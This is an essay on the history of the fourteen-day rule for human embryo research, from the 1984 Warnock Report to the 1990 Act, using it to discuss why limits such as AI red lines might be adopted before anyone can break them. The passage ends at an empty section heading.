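# Limits adopted before they bind: the fourteen-day rule on embryo research and AI red lines

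## What is the fourteen-day rule, and what could laboratories do when it was written?

The fourteen-day rule forbids keeping a human embryo alive in the laboratory for more than fourteen days after fertilisation, or past the appearance of a structure called the primitive streak if that comes sooner. A British government committee under the philosopher Mary Warnock proposed the rule in 1984, and Parliament wrote it into law in 1990. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, almost every country whose regulations specifically permit embryo research has some version of it, though *Human embryo research, stem cell-derived embryo models and in vitro gametogenesis* notes that the rule has no legal force in many places.

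No laboratory is known to have kept a human embryo alive for fourteen days by the time the committee proposed the limit. AI developers have since set similar limits. An AI red line is a stated behaviour, use or capability of AI systems that is not to be allowed, and companies drew some of these lines before any system had the ability in question. The embryo rule is decades older, and laboratories now have the technology to break it, so its history covers the years before the limit could be broken and some of the years after.

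### The first four weeks

Much of the argument over the rule depends on what an embryo is like at a given age. The Department of Health & Social Security's *Report of the Committee of Inquiry into Human Fertilisation and Embryology* (1984), commonly known as the Warnock Report, describes this almost day by day.

At fertilisation, the egg and sperm become a single cell, which divides into two, four, eight and then sixteen smaller cells. In the body, this happens while the embryo moves down the fallopian tube towards the uterus, which takes four to five days. At the two-cell stage, the cells can still separate and each form an embryo, so identical twins can arise this early. From about sixteen cells, the embryo is a loose cluster. Fluid then collects inside it, and it becomes a blastocyst, a hollow ball with a thin wall and a thicker patch on one side called the inner cell mass. The wall later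 forms part of the placenta and the surrounding membranes. Only the inner cell mass develops into the embryo proper, which is important when judging what laboratories had achieved by 1984.

Implantation, the embryo's entry into the lining of the uterus, begins on about the sixth day and is complete between the eleventh and the thirteenth. During this time a second fluid-filled space opens within the inner cell mass, and a flat plate of cells, the embryonic disc, forms between the two spaces. The disc's first recognisable feature is the primitive streak, a heap of cells that appears at one end on the fourteenth or fifteenth day. The streak marks the start of the body plan, when the embryo's cells begin to sort into the three layers from which all later tissues come. Sometimes two streaks form in one disc, and this is the last stage at which identical twins can arise.

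The embryo changes quickly after that. A groove that will become part of the nervous system appears by day seventeen. By day twenty-two or twenty-three, its edges have folded up and begun to fuse into the neural tube, which later forms the spinal cord. Jonathan Montgomery, in his introduction to the Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *Discussions concerning the statutory time limit for maintaining human embryos in culture* (2017), notes that researchers can examine embryos from miscarried pregnancies from around day twenty-eight. Between day fifteen and that point, they can learn very little from either laboratory culture or miscarried pregnancies.

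An embryo in a dish follows the same sequence for as long as it develops, but it has no uterus to implant in. At most, it attaches to the bottom of the dish.

### The wording of 1984 and of 1990

The fourteen-day limit predates the Warnock committee. *Should the 14‐day rule for embryo research become the 28‐day rule?* recounts that in 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board of the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare proposed a limit of fourteen days or the stage at which implantation ends.

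The British committee began work in July 1982, four years after the birth of Louise Brown, the first child conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF). In IVF, doctors combine egg and sperm outside the body. The committee's sixteen members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and an embryologist. They recommended that no live human embryo from IVF be "kept alive, if not transferred to a woman, beyond fourteen days after fertilisation", or used for research beyond that age. Time spent frozen would not count towards the limit, and breaking it would be a crime.

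The committee recommended a limit defined by a number of days. It mentioned the primitive streak only in its reasoning, as the beginning of the embryo's individual development, which most authorities put at about day fifteen.

For some years the fourteen-day rule was only advice. Montgomery writes that before the *Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act 1990*, no law prohibited embryo research and the only regulation was voluntary. Parliament then had to choose between banning the research outright and permitting it for certain purposes under licence, and it chose the latter. Section 3 of the Act makes it unlawful to create, keep or use an embryo in the laboratory without a licence. It also lists things that no licence can authorise, including "keeping or using an embryo after the appearance of the primitive streak".

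So the statute's primary test was the appearance of the streak, while the committee's had been the number of days. That test alone would have been awkward to enforce, since somebody has to look at the embryo and decide whether a streak is there. Parliament therefore added a presumption that every embryo has a streak once fourteen days are up, again leaving out time in storage. If an embryo develops quickly and shows a streak on day thirteen, the research must stop that day. If it develops slowly, or has stalled and will never form a streak, the research must still stop at fourteen days, because the law treats the streak as present even if none is visible.

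Montgomery concludes that the accurate name would be the "primitive streak rule". The text supports him, but the popular name better describes how the limit works in practice, because the day count is the part that anyone can check. Read literally, the Act is slightly stricter than the report, because it counts the day on which egg and sperm are mixed as the first of the fourteen. If a laboratory mixes them on 1 March, the last permitted day is 14 March, thirteen days later. Section 3 came fully into force on 1 August 1991, seven years after the committee reported.

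### How long embryos lived in the dish

Secondary accounts tend to give a single figure for how long laboratories could culture human embryos before 2016. Montgomery and *A 14-day limit for bioethics* both put it at about seven days. But the original papers report both shorter and longer times, and most of the disagreement comes from differences in which part of the embryo was still alive.

The first attempts to grow human embryos in the laboratory lasted only hours. In the 1940s Rock and Menkin, two researchers in Massachusetts, described a human egg that had divided into two cells after 40.5 hours in culture, in *In Vitro Fertilization and Cleavage of Human Ovarian Eggs*. Further progress came only with the work of the Cambridge physiologist Robert Edwards, whose account, Edwards (2001), is mostly about getting eggs to ripen. An earlier paper had put the ripening time at under twelve hours,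 but human eggs took about thirty-seven, and Edwards estimated that the error had delayed him by two years. By 1969 he and his colleagues had recorded every stage of human fertilisation in a dish.

Edwards had begun working with Jean Purdy and with Patrick Steptoe, a surgeon in Oldham who could collect eggs through a small incision. In 1970 they described embryos of up to sixteen cells. In January 1971 their paper *Human Blastocysts grown in Culture* reported a few that had developed much further, two of them into full blastocysts. Edwards later gave the age of such blastocysts as four to six days, and recalled that about half of all embryos faltered as they approached that stage.

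He also wrote that "some blastocysts grew to 9 days", with expanding embryonic discs. This is the longest figure for the period before the Warnock committee, but it comes from a memoir written three decades later. Edwards does not say how many of these embryos there were or give their dates, although he places them in his story before the first transfers to patients in 1972. He does include a photograph of one on day nine, out of its shell and with a large disc. The nine-day figure is therefore better supported than it would be by recollection alone, and it is hard to reconcile with the claim that seven days was the most anyone had managed.

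A firmer date is February 1984, five months before the committee's report was published. Fishel, Edwards and Evans (1984) reported in *Human Chorionic Gonadotropin Secreted by Preimplantation Embryos Cultured in vitro* that the fluid around two embryos they had cultured for more than seven days contained the hormone that pregnancy tests detect. Edwards adds in his memoir that the inner cell mass, the part that becomes the embryo, had grown only weakly in this work, so the outer cells were doing better.

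From 1988 onwards, some papers give a figure of fourteen days. *Chorionic gonadotropin secretion by human embryos in vitro* (1988) describes thirty-eight embryos, unfit for transfer or freezing, that were kept in culture for the full fourteen days. *Analysis of chorionic gonadotrophin secreted by cultured human blastocysts* (Lopata, Oliva and colleagues, 1997) compares the hormone that embryos released on day eleven with what they released on day fourteen. On the face of it, these laboratories had reached the limit long before 2016.

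Embryos could be kept in culture until day fourteen without developing to that stage, as an Oxford study shows. In *The role of pregnancy-specific β-1 glycoprotein (SP1) in assessing human blastocyst quality*, Saith, Bersinger and colleagues (1996) wanted a chemical test that would help doctors pick good blastocysts for transfer. With the regulator's approval, they cultured thirty-eight spare embryos until day fourteen, moving each one to fresh fluid every day and measuring a protein that the outer cells make. Thirty-two were blastocysts. The other six had stopped developing before that stage but were kept in culture until day fourteen like the rest. On the last day, five of the thirty-eight were still producing the protein. No embryo had produced it on all fourteen days, and in most the secretion stopped and started without any pattern. Saith and colleagues report no embryonic disc and no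 primitive streak.

"In culture for fourteen days" can therefore describe an embryo whose outer cells are still secreting, or one that stopped developing a week earlier. The phrase does not mean that the laboratory had grown a fourteen-day-old embryo in the sense that concerned the committee. The longest documented time for an embryo with a visible disc was Edwards's nine days. That record still stood in 2003, if *A 14-day limit for bioethics* is right that two teams were the first to reach twelve to thirteen days, in 2016.

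In 1984, no recorded culture had reached either of the rule's limits, fourteen days or the appearance of the primitive streak. The longest had stopped about five days short of the calendar limit. By the time Parliament voted in 1990, only the streak was still beyond anything on record, a change the usual account leaves out. A laboratory that could maintain secreting tissue until day fourteen could presumably have broken the calendar limit by leaving the dish in the incubator for another day or two.

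### What the committee expected

The committee knew it was proposing rules ahead of the science. Its terms of reference covered "potential developments", and it took this to mean that, in a field where the pace of discovery was unpredictable, it could respond only to what it knew and could realistically foresee. It devoted a chapter to possible future developments in research, many of them not yet practical, and noted there that its proposals would rule some of them out altogether.

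One of these was ectogenesis, the growth of a child from fertilisation to birth entirely outside the body. People had suggested to the committee that laboratories might keep embryos alive for longer and longer until this became possible. The committee replied that this was "beyond the time horizon within which this Inquiry feels it can predict", and that growing an embryo past fourteen days would in any case be a criminal offence under its proposals.

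The first reply concerns growing a child outside the womb, a far more distant prospect than keeping an embryo alive for a few more days in a dish, so it does not imply that day fourteen was also a long way off. The committee did not predict when anyone would reach day fourteen, and the chapter in which it set the limit does not say how long embryos then survived in culture. The second reply shows that the committee needed neither, because a ban at fourteen days would stop work towards ectogenesis at an early stage, whenever that work became possible.

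### Early limits, bright lines and durability

An early limit is one adopted before anyone can cross it. The 1984 proposal is a clear case, and the 1990 Act is a slightly less clear one, for the reason given above.

An early limit does not bind at first. A limit binds when it stops someone from doing what they could and otherwise would do, whether or not it is law. The fourteen-day rule had no legal force in the United States in 2016. But when a team there and another in Britain found that they could keep embryos developing into the second week, both ended their experiments by day fourteen or at the first sign of a streak, according to *Rethinking Human Embryo Research Policies*. In Britain, the rule was already law from August 1991, although no one at that time is known to have been able to grow an embryo as far as the streak.

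A bright line is a limit whose crossing can be established without judgement. Fourteen days is a bright line because a laboratory's records and a calendar are enough to show whether an embryo is over age. The appearance of the primitive streak is a less clear limit, since two embryologists might disagree over whether a faint thickening of cells counts. Parliament supplemented it with a fixed time limit by presuming that the streak has appeared by the end of fourteen days.

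Whether such a limit lasts can depend on what one looks at. Most plainly, it lasts if people obey it, as the American team of 2016 did with no statute to compel them. A limit can also last in its text, as the British rule has, with minor repairs. The fourteen days used to be counted from the day when egg and sperm were mixed. They are now counted from the day when, in the wording that Montgomery quotes, "the process of creating the embryo began". The number of days has not changed since 1990, according to the Progress Educational Trust's *UK regulator recommends extending human embryo research limit to 28 days*.

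A rule's text may stay the same while people become less willing to accept the rule as right. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses embryo research in Britain and enforces the fourteen-day limit, has recommended that the government extend the limit.

The remaining sense is coverage, or whether the rule still applies to everything it was meant to cover. Researchers can now grow embryo models, structures made from stem cells that imitate an embryo without fertilisation, and *A framework for the responsible reform of the 14-day rule* treats these as a considerable challenge to the rule. The difficulty lies in the original wording. The committee wrote of embryos "derived from in vitro fertilisation", and the Act of 1990 counted its fourteen days from the mixing of egg and sperm, which does not happen when an embryo model is made.

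## Did the rule cost anyone anything in 1984?

The fourteen-day rule seems to have stopped no experiment when the Warnock committee proposed it in 1984, because the longest recorded culture had ended about five days short of the limit. But the rule also excluded experiments that would become possible later. It required a political concession from scientists, who would have to accept other controls in return for permission to work below the limit. It required a moral concession from people who thought all embryo research was wrong, because they would have to accept a law that allowed some of it. Of these three burdens, the one on the opponents of research was the heaviest.

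### Who asked for how many days

The committee heard from nearly 300 organisations and specialists. Hammond-Browning (2015), in *Ethics, Embryos, and Evidence*, examined the ninety-seven submissions on embryo research that came from organisations. She counted thirty-three in favour of research, thirty-six against, and twenty-eight that gave no clear opinion. The House of Commons Library has since mislaid most of these submissions.

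People who would allow research disagreed about how long it should continue. The table below combines the limits in the report published by the Department of Health & Social Security with three that Hammond-Browning found in the submissions. The twenty-day proposal comes from the committee's internal papers, which turned up in a government repository in 2016. The sociologist Sarah Franklin later studied them in *Developmental Landmarks and the Warnock Report* (2019).

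| Proposed limit | Who proposed it | What happens at that point |
|---|---|---|
| About day 6 | Some groups that gave evidence; the Faculty of Medicine at Glasgow | Implantation begins |
| Days 11 to 13 | Medical Research Council; Royal College of Physicians | Implantation ends |
| Day 14 | British Medical Association | The primitive streak is about to appear |
| Day 17 | Royal College of Obstetricians and Gynaecologists | Early neural development begins |
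| Day 20 | The Home Office's Chief Inspector | No reason on record |
| Day 21 | Lothian Health Board; Royal College of Physicians of Edinburgh | No reason on record |
| Day 22 or 23, less a few days | Holders of what the committee called the "strictly utilitarian view" | The neural tube begins to close |

The utilitarian argument was that how an embryo is treated matters morally only if it can feel pain. The limit could then be set a few days before the first sign of a nervous system, for safety, or at the point when the nervous system starts to work. Nobody could date that point, but most people placed it considerably later in pregnancy.

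Some medical bodies wanted a limit longer than fourteen days. The obstetricians asked for seventeen days and the two Scottish bodies for twenty-one. Robert Edwards, the IVF pioneer, is listed among those who gave evidence, but the committee's report attributes no limit to him. Three committee members who opposed all embryo research wrote that "already voices are being raised" for work beyond the fourteenth day, but they named no one.

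The Medical Research Council, which funds much of Britain's medical research, asked for a slightly shorter limit than the committee recommended. The difference may be only in wording, because the Maternity Alliance, a charity, told the committee that it endorsed the Council's guidelines and that they set a limit of fourteen days. The Royal College of General Practitioners wanted no embryo research at all. It called experiments on human embryos unethical, partly because an embryo cannot consent.

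### How the committee arrived at fourteen

Mary Warnock herself would have accepted a much later limit, or none. After the committee met in October 1983, its secretary, Jenny Croft, wrote to colleagues that Warnock had privately told them she could find no objection to experiments on embryos at any stage. Croft thought Warnock nevertheless saw that public feeling required controls, and probably a cut-off point.

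The committee spent its entire next meeting, on 9 November, on embryo research. The first main item was a count of the letters it had received. Eight correspondents supported IVF, 123 opposed IVF or surrogacy, and another 284 objected specifically to experiments on embryos.

A briefing paper then offered three possible cut-off points, at five to six days, eleven to twelve days, and fourteen days. The secretariat warned in the paper that supporters of research often chose a cut-off for practical reasons, such as how long a laboratory could keep an embryo alive. A technical breakthrough could remove a limit set for that kind of reason.

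A second paper gave a reason that would not expire in this way. Its annex stressed how few of the early embryo's cells become "the embryo proper". Franklin thinks the annex very probably drew on the work of Anne McLaren, the senior biologist on the committee. McLaren wrote a discussion paper on where to set the limit, but nobody has found a copy.

The documents Franklin quotes show that the committee chose fourteen days in December, though she treats the November meeting as decisive. That meeting does seem to have settled the kind of argument the committee would use. On 11 November Croft told the Home Office that members had not yet decided on a cut-off, though she expected it to be "much earlier than the 20 days" its Chief Inspector had suggested. According to the December minutes, some members then proposed fourteen days, which they believed most scientists thought reasonable, and the committee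 agreed. It also wanted the rule to mention the end of implantation and the primitive streak, but the published recommendation left both out.

The committee wrote that development is continuous and that no single biological stage marks the point beyond which an embryo should not be kept alive in a dish. It still wanted a precise limit, "in order to allay public anxiety". It set the limit just before the primitive streak usually appears, which also suited those who had asked for a limit at the end of implantation.

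Franklin and a colleague interviewed both women in 2008. Warnock said the committee had "desperately needed" something people could count on a calendar. A stage of development would not work, because another scientist could always argue for a different stage or claim that a particular embryo was developing late. Croft called the justification "a bit tortuous", since there is no point at which an embryo becomes special. As she remembered it, the argument that persuaded most members was that, until the streak appears, nobody can tell whether the embryo will become one individual, two or none.

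Croft also said the committee had not wanted to base the limit on what laboratories could do, because sooner or later "some clever person" would keep an embryo going for twenty-one days and the limit would then lose its justification. She said this a quarter of a century later, but the 1983 briefing paper contains the same warning, so it is probably not hindsight.

### What scientists gave up

There is no record of anyone having to abandon an experiment because of the proposal. British scientists were already working under limits of their own. Norman Fowler, the minister responsible, told the House of Commons in November 1984 that the Medical Research Council had issued guidelines in 1982, and the obstetricians and the British Medical Association in 1983 (Hansard, 1984). According to Hammond-Browning, the Council's and the Association's guidelines both recommended fourteen days. A laboratory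 that followed either would therefore have stopped at the same point without the committee's proposal.

The rule was more likely to restrict future experiments. Rival proposals set the limit at seventeen to twenty-one days, so researchers lost roughly three to seven days. The primitive streak and the beginnings of the nervous system appear in that period, so researchers could not watch the human body plan form in a dish. The limit also ruled out more speculative projects. People had suggested to the committee that doctors might one day grow a replacement kidney inside an embryo cloned from the patient, which could hardly happen within two weeks of fertilisation.

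The committee does not seem to have thought these losses were remote. According to the Progress Educational Trust's *The Warnock Report and the 14 day rule*, the committee's members never expected researchers to need more than thirty years to keep an embryo alive for thirteen days. If so, they believed they were ruling out work that some scientists working at the time would live to attempt.

They could still have thought that little would be lost. The research the committee most wanted to protect concerned infertility and inherited disease, and much of it dealt with fertilisation and the first days afterwards. The bioethicist Sarah Chan, whom Hammond-Browning quotes, calls the fourteen-day limit a "fortuitous intersection", partly because scientists could do most of the useful research before that stage. The minority who would want to study the third week stood to lose, as did the patients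 who might have benefited from their findings.

The largest concession for scientists was the end of self-regulation rather than the fourteen-day limit. The committee proposed a statutory authority with a lay chairman, substantial lay membership and its own inspectors, and it wanted unauthorised use of an embryo to be a crime. Each project would need its own licence, and applicants would have to state roughly how many embryos the work required, how many days the embryos would live, and why only human embryos would do. The committee accepted that some people would see such controls as an infringement of "clinical or academic freedom".

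These controls applied to an embryo on its second day as much as to one on its thirteenth, so they affected every laboratory in the field. The fourteen-day limit did not restrict any work then under way. Accounts of the compromise that mention only this limit therefore leave out most of what scientists conceded.

### What opponents of embryo research gave up

In 1984 the limit offered very little to someone who believed that no embryo should die for research. Laboratories could not grow an embryo to the stage the committee had in mind, so a ban on going further would save hardly any. Scientists gave up little for the same reason. Their opponents were being asked to accept a law that let researchers destroy embryos at every age they could actually study.

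Many opponents read the proposal this way. In Hansard's *Human Fertilisation Warnock Report*, one peer lists experiments up to fourteen days alongside the freezing and sale of embryos as things the committee would allow. The anti-abortion group LIFE complained that the committee's treatment of the case against research was so inadequate that it was dishonest.

The choice of the primitive streak did not help to persuade opponents of the research. Many objected because an embryo can become a person, and it has that potential on day ten as much as on day sixteen. Hammond-Browning notes that the philosopher John Harris made the same criticism. He argued that the streak shows how many individuals may develop but has no bearing on whether an embryo has the potential to become a person.

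Strictly speaking, the firmest opponents of embryo research conceded nothing. Three of the committee's sixteen members, Madeline Carriline, John Marshall and Jean Walker, signed the report but dissented from the recommendation to allow research. They argued that it is wrong to create something with the potential to become a person and then deliberately destroy it. They also expected the restrictions to give way, with doctors collecting more eggs than treatment required, "spare" embryos becoming a euphemism, and researchers pressing for more time.

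The people who did make a moral concession stood between the two camps. Four other committee members accepted research on embryos left over from IVF treatment but refused to let scientists create embryos for the purpose. They argued that creating an embryo with no possibility of implantation could not be consistent with its special status, and they feared that deliberate creation would lead to routine and less worthwhile experiments. The Church of England's Board for Social Responsibility was similarly divided. A majority concluded that an embryo in its first fourteen days was "not yet entitled to the same respect and protection" as one implanted in the womb.

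The four dissenters and the three members who opposed all research left a majority of only nine to seven in favour of creating embryos for research. Studying fertilisation sometimes produces an embryo, so a ban on creating embryos for research would have stopped that work altogether. It would also have prevented research on whether frozen eggs could be fertilised safely. The committee therefore came within two votes of recommending a limit that would have stopped research that scientists could already do. No member dissented to ask for a limit longer than fourteen days.

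### Parliament, 1984 to 1990

Parliament argued about whether to allow embryo research, and hardly at all about whether the limit should be fourteen days or seventeen. In Hansard's record of the opening of the Commons debate on 23 November 1984, nobody asked for a later limit. Harry Greenway, a Conservative, interrupted Fowler to ask for an assurance that the government regarded the embryo as "totally sacred from conception". Fowler did not give it. He quoted the Church of England board's two opposed positions and told members that they and the government would have to decide between them. Michael Meacher, speaking from the Labour front bench, named research on live embryos and surrogate motherhood as the report's most contentious subjects.

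Three months later, in February 1985, the Commons voted by 238 to 66 for the Unborn Children (Protection) Bill, which would have prevented any experimental use of IVF embryos. Enoch Powell, a former Conservative minister who by then sat as an Ulster Unionist, had introduced it. The bill never became law. Losing the three days between the committee's proposed limit and the obstetricians' was trivial compared with a ban that would have stopped the work of every British laboratory experimenting on human embryos.

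The fourteen-day limit had been public for seven months when MPs voted for Powell's bill by more than three to one, so it did not win them over at first, though it may have helped later. The vote is also evidence against a common account of the rule, in which scientists offered the limit and received permission in return. The committee's secretariat had hoped for something like that exchange. Its 1983 briefing paper advised that the public would accept research only within clearly defined limits.

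The majority had reversed by 1990. On 23 April that year the Commons voted by 364 to 193 to allow research under licence. Votes against research had fallen by only forty-five since 1985, while votes in favour had risen by almost three hundred. Many of the new supporters must have been MPs who had not voted on Powell's bill or had entered the Commons since.

Hammond-Browning, drawing on the sociologist Michael Mulkay, attributes the change to scientists who presented a united front while their religious opponents became more divided. Supporters of research had put little emphasis on inherited disease in the early debates, but by the later ones it was often their main subject. According to Franklin, Warnock and McLaren lobbied almost constantly throughout these years. Their work included defending the distinction between the early embryo and "the embryo proper", which critics attacked as spurious.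 The limit probably helped, because it allowed MPs to support research on inherited disease without supporting research on embryos of every age. None of these accounts separates the limit's effect from that of the licensing system or the medical arguments.

### Depth, and why compliance before 2016 shows little

For decades after the rule became law, no British laboratory is known to have broken it. This is weak evidence of success, because a rule that requires little is easy to obey.

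The political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom (1996) made this argument about treaties in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* Other scholars had observed that governments usually keep their agreements and are rarely punished for breaking them, and had concluded that enforcement matters less than people think. The three replied that governments choose which treaties to sign, and often sign those that require little more than they would have done anyway. High compliance may then reflect easy promises. It gives little reason to expect that governments would keep a harder promise without the threat of punishment, since they would gain more by breaking it.

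They defined a rule's depth as how much it changes what its parties would otherwise have done. Parties can comply perfectly with a rule that has almost no depth, so their compliance record has to be compared with an estimate of what they would have done without the rule.

The United States had no fourteen-day law, so it provides a rough comparison. In April 2004 the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised the White House, recommended a ban on using embryos beyond ten to fourteen days, but made no recommendation about research on younger ones. Alison McCook, in *Panel limits use of embryos*, asked Yuval Levin, the Council's deputy staff director, what effect this would have. Levin answered that most of the IVF embryos in use were at the five- to six-day stage, and that the recommendations "don't limit research as it's practiced now". This is only one official's remark to a journalist,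 but it suggests that American researchers were stopping more than a week before day fourteen without a law requiring it.

British compliance before 2016 probably had the same explanation. The limit may have made a few laboratories discard a dish slightly sooner, but it is hard to name anything else it prevented. The licensing rules had a much larger effect, since they changed what every embryo laboratory had to do from the day they came into force. Compliance with those rules is better evidence that British scientists would obey a law that burdened them.

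The fourteen-day limit might have slowed research in a way nobody could see, by discouraging scientists from working on longer cultures. The committee's surprise at the delay fits this explanation, but it fits equally well if the work was harder than its members had expected. The American record favours the second explanation, because the American team of 2016 reached the second week no sooner than the British one, though no statute restricted it. This evidence is weak, since American researchers also knew of the limit.

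Downs, Rocke and Barsoom were writing about the depth of treaties, meaning how much a treaty requires of the governments that sign it. An early limit can become deeper without any change in its wording, because depth depends on what people are able to do. The fourteen-day rule barely restricted a laboratory whose embryos failed after a week, but it would restrict one whose embryos were still developing on day thirteen much more.

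## Why adopt a limit that nobody can yet break?

If people give up little by adopting a limit early but would give up more once they were able to cross it, its supporters have a reason to seek agreement early. The fuller case for early limits also includes claims about what people know at that stage, how they coordinate and what the public will tolerate. Events in 1984 support some of these claims much better than others.

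### Before anyone has a stake in crossing

*Social Control of Technological Risks*, an article in the UCLA Law Review, describes how groups with a stake in a technology's continued use gather around it until they can obstruct effective control. Before the technology works, these groups have little to defend, because no patient depends on it and nobody has built a career on it.

Mary Warnock's *Moral Thinking and Government Policy* (1985) explains why her committee decided against banning artificial insemination with donor sperm, although many people had moral doubts about it. Doctors already recommended the practice, the National Health Service provided it, and a woman could arrange it without a doctor. A ban would have been impossible to enforce, or would have meant searching people's homes. It would also have driven the practice underground, with a greater risk of inherited disease. The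 committee therefore recommended licensing donor insemination, but it wanted to make commercial surrogacy agencies criminal. Warnock attributes the difference mainly to the public's far greater hostility to surrogacy, but the fact that people were already using donor insemination clearly made a ban harder to contemplate.

Nobody was growing embryos past fourteen days, so banning it disturbed no one in this way. The committee's divisions fit the claim, since members split over creating embryos for research, which laboratories could already do, but not over the number of days. The comparison is imperfect, because creating embryos in order to destroy them also raised a separate moral objection. The medical bodies that had asked for a later limit did foresee a loss, though apparently not one they thought worth fighting hard to prevent.

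### Not knowing which side one will be on

The economist James Buchanan argued that people can agree on rules more easily than on particular decisions. A rule covers many cases over many years, so each person finds it hard to work out whether it will help or hurt them. Behind this "veil of uncertainty", even a selfish person has reason to choose a rule that would be tolerable either way. The economics website Econlib gives his standard example, the law on who pays for accidents. Hardly anyone knows whether they will one day cause an accident or suffer one, so almost everyone could accept the same rule. This uncertainty is real, whereas in the philosopher John Rawls's better-known "veil of ignorance" people only imagine that they do not know who they are.

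The further away a decision's effects are, the harder it should be for the person making it to tell whom it will benefit. The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2001) considers a decision that will mainly affect the descendants of the person making it. He notes that if the effects lie far enough ahead, she cannot predict what her descendants will be like, and so cannot favour them even if she wants to. A limit adopted before anyone can break it seems to be a decision of this type.

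Embryologists already knew in 1984 that if anyone came to want more days, it would be them, and opponents of research knew that they themselves would not. On Buchanan's argument, one would expect near-unanimity, but neither the committee nor the Commons in 1990 came close. Warnock wrote that there could be no halfway opinion on whether to permit research at all.

People were uncertain how much they stood to gain or lose. A couple who disliked embryo research could not know whether they would later need a treatment that came out of it. Scientists could not know which laboratory would first reach day fourteen, or whether the third week would be worth studying. This uncertainty probably made the limit easier for scientists to accept, but it did not make them impartial, since they still knew whether they stood to gain or lose from it.

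*Magna Carta Club*, a post on the blog Bet On It, objects to Buchanan more bluntly, arguing that most constitutional rules permanently lock in existing political advantages. An opponent of embryo research could have said the same of the 1984 proposal, since it protected everything laboratories could then do and forbade only work that was not yet possible.

### A line that people expect each other to keep

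The economist Thomas Schelling asked a small, unscientific sample of people where and when they would try to meet someone in New York if the two could not communicate. A majority chose Grand Central Station out of thousands of possible places, and nearly all chose noon. Noon is the correct answer only because each person expects the other to expect it. Schelling called such a solution a focal point.

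A limit can work in the same way. A scientist deciding when to stop an experiment will want to know what colleagues, funders and regulators would consider too far. If they all expect fourteen days, a laboratory that continues to day fifteen will have to explain itself to all of them, whereas if each has a different number in mind, the laboratory can find someone who approves.

Schelling's later work on nuclear weapons shows why the line should also be simple. In his Nobel lecture, *An Astonishing Sixty Years*, Schelling (2005) asked why no government had used even a small nuclear weapon in war since 1945, when by about 1960 some were less powerful than the largest conventional bombs. One answer was that there is no natural stopping place between a small nuclear weapon and a large one. The neutron bomb was designed to kill by radiation with relatively little damage to buildings. Its opponents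 argued that this mildness would tempt commanders to use it where they would not use other nuclear weapons, blurring the line between nuclear and conventional war.

Fourteen days became a focal point, though it was not the only candidate. It already appeared in medical guidelines, and the members who proposed it believed that most scientists thought it reasonable. Schelling's subjects chose noon in a similar way. Warnock called the committee's judgement "intuitive, and, perhaps, sentimental". This is not a serious flaw in a focal point, since people only need to converge on it.

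The fourteen-day limit, however, was a weaker focal point than Schelling's line between using no nuclear weapons and using some, because it only separated some embryo research from slightly more. The committee had described the embryo's development as continuous. A line at fertilisation would have separated none from some, but the opponents of research were defending that line. Once Parliament had allowed research on day ten, anyone could ask why it should not allow research on day sixteen, and the answer had to rest on the primitive streak or on the usefulness of having a fixed number.

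### Binding later decisions

One argument for adopting a limit early is that a society can think more clearly about it before there are eager researchers, hopeful patients and a working method. This is a form of self-binding, in which people who expect to be tempted restrict their own choices while they are still calm. The political theorist Jon Elster made Ulysses the standard illustration of self-binding, because Ulysses had his crew tie him to the mast so that he could hear the Sirens without steering towards them.

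The committee's staff reasoned similarly when they warned against basing the limit on what laboratories could do. But the comparison with Ulysses fails because he restrained himself, while a committee or a parliament mostly restrains other people, many of whom are not yet working in the field. A legislator who has no wish to see embryos kept for three weeks gives up nothing by forbidding it. Warnock reportedly saw no objection to experiments at any stage, so she can hardly have been guarding against her own later weakness.

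The British Parliament also cannot easily bind itself, because any later Parliament can repeal an Act by an ordinary majority. At most, the 1990 Act could make changing the limit slow and conspicuous.

Binding has another use, which fits the embryo case better. Suppose that a member of Parliament approves of research in the first few days but is appalled by experiments on much older embryos. If she thinks that allowing the first will lead to allowing the second, she may vote against both. If she trusts a limit to prevent the later experiments, she can vote for the early research. A limit has this effect only on people who trust it, and the three committee members who opposed all embryo research did not.

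### A boundary the public can see

Warnock thought almost everyone wanted a law, but for different reasons. The public wanted to be certain that "no nameless horrors" were going on in laboratories. Scientists wanted to work without private prosecutions or disruption by protesters, and many also wanted others to share the burden of deciding what was morally acceptable. She added that Britain had an elaborate system for regulating experiments on live animals but none for experiments on human embryos.

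A limit set in days gives this kind of assurance more easily than a moral principle does. Warnock pointed out that if only the embryo's pain mattered, a scientist could keep embryos alive for weeks under anaesthetic, which she believed nobody would tolerate. A fourteen-day limit rules this out without anyone having to establish what an embryo feels.

She was defending her own report, and the votes in Parliament give her view mixed support. The MPs who backed Enoch Powell's bill in 1985 also wanted legislation, but they wanted a ban. The 1990 majority for research fits her view better.

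A visible boundary could reassure people just as well after the technology arrives, so the argument also doesn't show that a limit has to come early. Warnock had a separate reason for the timing. She wrote that the members' most important point of agreement may have been that Parliament needed to pass some law or other soon, before embryology went much further. She thought moral opinion could remain divided, but the law had to be definite and the same for everyone.

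### Deciding before the facts are in

The best-known argument against acting early comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, who in 1980 described a dilemma about when to control a technology. While a technology is young, people can still control it, but they do not know enough about its harmful consequences to justify doing so. By the time they know enough, control has become expensive and slow. Genus and Stirling quote and discuss the dilemma in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. Croy (1996), in *Collingridge and Educational Technology*, recast it as a formal argument. A technology is at either an early or a late stage, and each stage brings its own undesirable result, so waiting only replaces one with the other.

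Adopting a limit early avoids the difficulty of imposing control late, but it means acting with less knowledge. How much that matters depends on what people don't know. Collingridge worried about harms that nobody could foresee. The Warnock committee already knew that research destroys the embryo, and laboratory work could not settle how much that matters morally. The committee could not know what scientists might learn from the third week or whom it might help, so it was more at risk of forbidding something valuable than of overlooking a danger. It also did not know about later techniques, such as embryo models, to which its wording would not clearly apply.

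Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge's remedy was for decision-makers to keep options open, favour choices that are easy to correct, and treat debate about a technology as ongoing. This is awkward for supporters of early limits, because the features that would help a limit survive, such as a statute and a public promise, also make it hard to correct if it turns out to be wrong.

Supporters of early limits reply that an early ban keeps more options open than early permission does. Parliament could forbid a fifteenth day of embryo research at first and allow it later, but it would struggle to withdraw permission once laboratories and patients had come to rely on it. I think this is right, but only while the ban remains easy to lift. In an if-then commitment for AI, a developer promises in advance to take a stated measure once a system reaches a stated capability, which is meant to delay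 the burden until then.

### What a free promise is worth

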